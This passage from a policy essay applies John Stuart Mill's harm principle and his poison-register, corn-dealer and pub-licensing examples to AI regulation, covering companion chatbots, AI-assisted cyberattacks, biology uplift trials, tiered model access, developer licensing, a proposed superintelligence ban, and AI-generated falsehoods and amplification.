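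A user in full control of himself can also find it hard to leave because the company holds years of his conversations. In February 2023 Replika's developer removed erotic role play without warning, and many users grieved as if they had lost a partner. They had no version of the companion to take elsewhere. The law could require companies to give users a copy of their conversations and to let them cancel in one step. If the widower still went back to his companion every evening, his daughter would have better evidence that he wanted to.

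## When does harm to others justify restricting AI tools?

An AI model that can break into computers, or help somebody make a virus, endangers people who have never used it, whereas a companion chatbot mainly endangers its user. The harm principle therefore lets the state act, but most rules would also burden the model's honest users, who are nearly all of them. Mill faced the same difficulty with poison, which Victorian households bought to kill rats, though a few people bought it to murder relatives.

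### How a poison register deters murder

Mill would not ban poison, because it also has honest uses. He relies instead on what Bentham called "preappointed evidence". The law already required signatures and witnesses for contracts, to provide proof if the parties later quarrelled. In *On Liberty* Mill extends this to goods that are easily used for crime. The seller would record the exact time of the sale, the buyer's details, the quantity and the stated purpose. If the buyer has no prescription, the law may also require a third person to be present.

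Britain already had such a law for one poison. The Arsenic Act of 1851 made sellers keep a register, and required a witness if the seller did not know the buyer.

A poisoner usually relies on nobody connecting him with the death. The register does not stop him from buying arsenic, but if a doctor finds arsenic in the body, the police can look up who bought some. Lying about his purpose does not help him much, because if he said he had rats and had none, the lie is evidence against him. An honest buyer loses a few minutes. Mill preferred the register to a doctor's certificate because the buyer needs nobody's permission. The register burdens people who would never hurt anyone, but the harm-prevention reading allows this if the rule as a whole prevents murders.

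AI tools are in constant use, and the police may be unable to reach someone who uses them to harm others. Mill, writing about the sale of poisons, could assume that a shopkeeper sold them only occasionally and that a poisoner lived within reach of the police.

### What harm have AI tools done?

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers rely on "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Developers built this software to test defences. One such framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

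Figures from Japan support the same conclusion. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures do not show how many, and a single flaw in popular software can produce hundreds of reports in a week. Even so, a Millian has little reason to doubt that these tools help people do definite damage to others.

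It is less clear that restricting AI is the best remedy. The NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between strengthening defence and weakening offence, and warns that restricting offensive capabilities may also degrade useful ones. A law that made companies fix known weaknesses in systems holding other people's data would not restrict anyone's use of AI, and Mill could treat fixing them as an ordinary duty to others.

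Good practice may not be enough for long, though. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. Nobody had planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The best public evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from tests rather than attacks. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published a test on practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even though each expert answered questions from their own speciality. But answering questions is easier than growing a virus. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI models finished the core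 tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do with one now.

### Identity checks and logs

The closest equivalent to Mill's register would be a rule that AI companies verify customers' identities and record their purposes before giving them tools for hacking or advanced biology. A consultant would show identification, state that she tests hospital networks, and get access. If somebody later used her account to attack a hospital, the police would have a record to start from.

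Logging everything that customers type goes much further. The poison register recorded each sale, but not what the buyer did afterwards. A chatbot's log can contain years of a person's questions about their marriage, health and politics. The legal scholar Vincent Blasi (2024) explains in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* that Mill treated thought and discussion as a single activity because people often have to express an opinion to find out whether they really hold it. Many people now do this with a chatbot. A law that made companies keep these conversations for the police would therefore be more like collecting diaries than registering poison. It would probably also deter lawful questions, as publicity about surveillance seems to have deterred people from reading about terrorism on Wikipedia.

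Software could scan the conversations and keep only the suspicious ones, but serious crime is so rare that most of the conversations it flagged would be innocent, as happens with crime prediction. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million daily conversations are with somebody planning a serious crime. If the scanner caught 90 of these and wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in a thousand, the police would have to read more than 1,100 innocent conversations for each one with somebody planning a crime.

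A Millian could accept a register of who has access to the most dangerous functions of AI tools, and when, but require the police to get a judge's warrant before reading what anyone wrote. The register would still keep most of its value as evidence.

Even a good register would miss many attackers. The NCSC says they often use cheap open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, or buy access from illegal resellers. Open models have no seller to keep a register, and the illegal resellers are criminals themselves. An attacker in a country that will not extradite him also has little reason to care whether he is on the register.

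For biological weapons, the state could place the register at a later step, when someone orders DNA. A person who wants to build a virus may need to place such an order, and many companies that make DNA already check both the customer and the sequence. These orders resemble sales of poison much more than conversations with an AI do. Relatively few people place them, nearly all for professional reasons, and a record of the order reveals little about what the buyer thinks.

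### Restricted access for vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its ability to hack, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. By November the company was offering a later model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

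This arrangement resembles the doctor's certificate that Mill rejected, because the applicant needs somebody's permission. But Mill objected to requiring a certificate "in all cases", which would have obstructed legitimate uses of poison. Most people's legitimate uses of AI don't require the ability to break into a network, and they can still use Fable for everything else. The restriction mainly burdens people who need that ability for their work but have no suitable employer, such as a student who looks for security flaws in her spare time.

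Anthropic is a company, and a seller who turns a customer away is not usually compelling anybody. If the state required all developers to do the same, that would be compulsion, and the state would have to show that a register of buyers was not enough. It could show this most easily for biological weapons. A register works by making people afraid of getting caught, which does not deter somebody who expects to die in the attack. Refusing him access can still stop him, unless an open model is equally capable.

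Whoever decides on applications also has power over the applicants. A company could refuse a security researcher who had embarrassed it, and a government could refuse one who had found flaws in its spyware. Published criteria and an independent appeal would reduce this danger and make permission depend more on meeting standards that are open to everyone.

### Licences for developers

A state could also license the companies that build powerful models, following Mill's proposal for pubs. He would have given licences only to people "of known or vouched-for respectability", and let the authorities withdraw them for repeated breaches of the peace or if criminals used the pub to plan offences. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs.

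By analogy, the state may require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft and respond to reports of misuse. It may withdraw the licence of a company that repeatedly fails to meet these conditions, but it should license every company that meets them. A licence that only three firms could afford would limit the number of developers, as a quota would.

Mill opposed barring people from a profession because they had no certificate, but this objection seems weaker against licences for AI developers. A patient chooses to see an unlicensed healer, whereas a hospital that loses its records to hackers did not choose the AI model the hackers used.

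A publican can throw out a troublemaker, but a developer who has published an open model cannot take it back or see who is using it. A licence that required developers to monitor misuse would therefore amount to a ban on open models. Open models also let people study, adapt and run AI without depending on a large company, which Mill would have counted in their favour. The state should therefore require monitoring only for models whose dangerous abilities go well beyond those of models people can already download.

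### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. That month Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

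A ban on existing AI systems is the kind of prohibition Mill rejected. It would take useful tools from millions of people who harm nobody to stop the few who harm others.

Superintelligence is a different case because the bill's supporters fear the system itself as well as its users, whereas poison does no harm until somebody uses it. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, every use of it endangers strangers, however honest the user's purpose. It would then be much like a poison that is good only for murder, which Mill would have banned. If developers can control it, a ban might deprive people of cures for diseases and much else. Whether the ban is justified therefore depends mainly on whether such a system can be controlled, and nobody can yet answer that with confidence.

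Casar's narrower ban would be easier to justify because it would restrict a few companies. Everyone else would keep the AI they have, though they would wait longer for better models.

### Should the state act on a large but uncertain risk?

Mill's test requires a "definite risk of damage", but nobody knows how likely AI is to help someone cause a pandemic. If *p* is the chance of a disaster in a given year and *L* is the number of people it would kill, the expected number of deaths is

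*p* × *L*.

Suppose a pandemic would kill ten million people, and experts put the yearly chance that a particular biology model causes one at between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths is then between 10 and 10,000 a year. At the lower figure, the model may well prevent more deaths than it causes, because it helps researchers find medicines. At the higher figure, the burden of even strict controls would look small. The decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure, because the event has not happened.

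Mill's text leaves some room for precaution. He wanted society to bear "contingent" injuries, where nobody can say who is hurt or how. In the pandemic case, we can describe how the harm would happen. A would-be murderer gets the knowledge he lacks from the model and makes a virus that kills strangers. The risk is definite in that sense, even if it is small.

Mill's case for liberty also provides a reason for precaution. He would let people make mistakes largely because they and others can learn from them. As Blasi notes, Mill thought the whole value of human judgement depended on the fact that "it can be set right when it is wrong". A society can learn from a failed commune or a foolish newspaper, but it may not recover from a disaster that kills a large part of its population, and punishing the culprit afterwards would do little to help.

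Mill, however, warned that the government's preventive function is easy to abuse. Even a chemistry textbook makes some crimes easier. If a merely possible catastrophe justifies restrictions, an official who lacks evidence can always imagine a larger one. A one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to eight expected deaths, and no experiment could show that the chance was lower.

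Restrictions can also lead to deaths. At the beginning of November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. A rule that kept capable models from defenders would have left some of those flaws unpatched. If only governments and a few companies may use the most capable AI, they gain a power over everybody else that Mill would also have considered dangerous.

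Measures that restrict more freedom should probably require more evidence. A plausible route to mass death is enough to justify a register of DNA orders, which barely burdens honest people. It may also justify temporary limits on a model's most dangerous functions while researchers find out what novices can do with it. They could repeat Active Site's trial with each new generation of models, and the limits could expire unless the results supported them. A permanent ban on models that people already use should require much stronger evidence. This approach works less well for superintelligence, because a test that went badly might itself cause a disaster.

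### The corn dealer's house

AI can also cause harm by producing words and pictures, which Mill protects more strongly than trade in poison. His corn dealer example shows where that protection ends. A newspaper may accuse corn dealers of starving the poor, but a person who shouts the accusation to an excited mob outside a dealer's house, or hands it to them on a placard, may deserve punishment, because in that setting the words are "a positive instigation to some mischievous act".

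Blasi argues that Mill is classifying what the speaker is doing, not estimating how much harm will follow. As evidence, he points out that Mill never considers how much more harm the newspaper might do by reaching more people. That is a good point, but the details of the example suggest that likely harm matters too, because the mob is excited and standing outside the victim's house, which makes violence more likely.

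Suppose a man instructs AI agents to find angry people who live near a hostel for asylum seekers. The agents send each of them a message saying that a resident has killed a child, with the hostel's address and a time to meet. The recipients read it at home, before there is a mob, but the man intends the message to create one. Mill's reasons for punishing a speaker who denounces corn dealers to a mob outside a corn dealer's house apply to this man too. If a chatbot repeats the accusation to a student who asks what started a riot, its role is like that of the newspaper in Mill's example, and the state should not interfere.

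*Silicon Speech* (Lensing, 2026) reports on a November 2026 debate at Vanderbilt University, where three First Amendment experts discussed whether AI output deserves protection. Some people think it doesn't, because no person is speaking. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that protecting it is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may say. Mill's reasoning supports much of this. He thought silencing an opinion robs the people who might have heard it, so it matters little whether the source has rights of its own. If a government banned chatbots from criticising its tax policy, voters would lose the criticism.

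But Mill also said that people need to hear opinions from "persons who actually believe them". A chatbot that sets out the case for a tax cut gives its user an argument to consider. A thousand automated accounts that pose as nurses and shopkeepers in favour of the cut also give false evidence about what other people think. A law against automated accounts posing as people would leave every argument available.

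### When may the state restrict AI-generated falsehoods?

Mill defends false opinions because people understand the truth better when they have to answer them. This defence covers someone who sincerely denies that a vaccine works, but it hardly covers someone who uses AI to fake a recording of a doctor saying it doesn't, because that person is forging evidence rather than offering an opinion. Blasi likewise places disinformation outside the discussion that Mill protects absolutely.

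The harm principle still limits which fakes the state may punish. Chan, in *Regulating AI-Generated Misinformation*, argues on Millian grounds that the state should censor AI-generated misinformation only if it invades people's rights. On this view the law could punish someone who clones a woman's voice to get money from her father, or who tells voters the wrong date for an election, but not someone who makes a fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket. *Digital Hate Review* reports that AI-generated images of Nazi concentration camps spread on social media in the summer of 2025, apparently because platforms paid for popular posts. These images are a harder case because they misled people about history, yet it is difficult to name anyone whose rights they violated. On Chan's test the state should leave them to historians and the platforms.

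Curl and Rozenshtein report that more than half of US states have banned deceptive AI-generated campaign material or required disclaimers on it. Federal courts blocked California's and Hawaii's laws because the laws were broad enough to deter parody and satire. Mill would probably have shared the courts' concern, because the officials who decide which campaign videos are deceptive may have an interest in the result.

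Labels are easier to defend. California requires generative AI developers to make it possible to mark content as AI-generated. Few viewers would object to knowing that a video is synthetic, just as few buyers object to knowing that a bottle contains poison. Labels fail when people remove them or use a model that never adds them, and viewers may then trust an unlabelled fake more than they should.

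### Is Mill's case for free speech obsolete?

Blasi lists many ways in which digital technology has changed discussion since Mill's day. Speakers compete for attention by exaggerating. Companies decide what people see based on what they will click on, and audiences can more easily avoid views they dislike. A campaign can drown out its opponents by filling the internet with noise, and a dangerous speaker needs to persuade only a tiny share of a huge audience.

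Blasi concludes that Mill's argument survives. It rests on the benefits of free discussion for society as a whole, so its critics have to show that these benefits have shrunk, not just that discussion has become less pleasant. He also counts gains, such as new voices that can now find an audience and information that anyone can look up. If people find it harder to keep an open mind, he thinks the ideal matters more. Mill complained in 1836 that the public was coming under the influence of "not he who speaks most wisely, but he who speaks most frequently", yet he still wrote *On Liberty* 23 years later.

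Blasi is convincing about opinions, including dangerous ones, but less convincing about flooding, which he admits speakers can carry out with genuine opinions as well as lies. His remedy is for audiences to develop the strength of character to resist it. That may help people resist a slogan they see repeatedly, but it cannot help them work out which strangers are real.

### Does amplification change the argument?

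In *The Death of History* (2026), an essay on the revival of Holocaust denial, the historian Niall Ferguson and the AI researcher John-Clark Levin argue that social media algorithms promote whatever keeps people watching, which favours clips too short to contain an argument. Historians can't refute an eight-second video of a teenager making a coded gesture the way they can refute a claim about the number of dead. AI-driven accounts then fill the comments with approval, so young viewers believe most people agree. Ferguson and Levin write that Mill could not have foreseen such a polluted public sphere.

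Levin took up the subject again in September 2026 as a guest at a symposium. According to *Mill versus the Algorithm* (Berlinski, 2026), the topic was whether the internet, AI and algorithms should change people's view of the value of free speech. This is a more serious challenge to Mill than whether hateful speech is harmful. Mill defended discussion because it corrects errors, and that defence fails if algorithms reliably spread errors faster than anyone can correct them.

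The essay offers some evidence that correction is failing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that only two of the 100 most-viewed posts denying the Holocaust on X had a visible fact-check from users. Where posts did get one, about 78% of the views came before it appeared. The evidence that algorithms cause the beliefs is weaker. After Ferguson and Levin watched a few right-leaning videos on TikTok, six of the next ten videos TikTok showed them were Hitler's speeches, but that was a single trial. They also cite a poll in which 18% of voters aged 18 to 22 said that Jews had had a negative impact on the United States, compared with about 6% of those aged 45 and over, but the two age groups differ in many ways besides the videos they watch.

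Other writers think the essay gives up too soon. Lévy (2026), in *History Is Not Dead. It Is Under Attack*, replies that the battle is only beginning. Share (2026), in *Have Historians Really Failed in the Fight Against Holocaust Denial?*, points out that anyone who wants to learn about the Holocaust can now access far more knowledge than earlier generations could. An article from Heterodox Academy, an American group that promotes open inquiry, argues that personalised feeds differ from partisan newspapers only in degree, and that people will probably learn to judge them.

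Ferguson and Levin do not call for censorship either. They would like platforms to have proof that users are human, but they worry that passport checks would help governments track dissidents. A register of everyone who comments on politics would be much worse than a register of people who buy arsenic. Ferguson and Levin put more hope in stigma, and want people to disapprove of sharing "rage bait" as they disapprove of sneezing in a crowded lift. Mill allowed public disapproval of malice and dishonesty in debate, as long as it applied equally to all sides. But disapproval does not deter automated accounts, because they cannot feel it.

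Comparing speech to a disease has its own danger. Balkin (2023) describes how the companies that govern online speech now think of it in terms of hygiene, epidemics and probabilities instead of individual rights. An official who thinks of opinions as infections will want to stop them before they spread and will have little reason to ask whether they are true.

A Millian can respond to amplification by regulating how messages spread rather than their content. A law could require automated accounts to identify themselves, forbid platforms from counting those accounts' activity as likes or views, and let users switch off recommendations based on their past behaviour. These rules would apply equally to a Holocaust denier's bots and a historian's. A law that ordered platforms to hide Holocaust denial would not be neutral in this way, because it would single out an opinion, however false and hateful.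 If neutral rules failed and the errors kept spreading, Levin's challenge would be much harder to answer.
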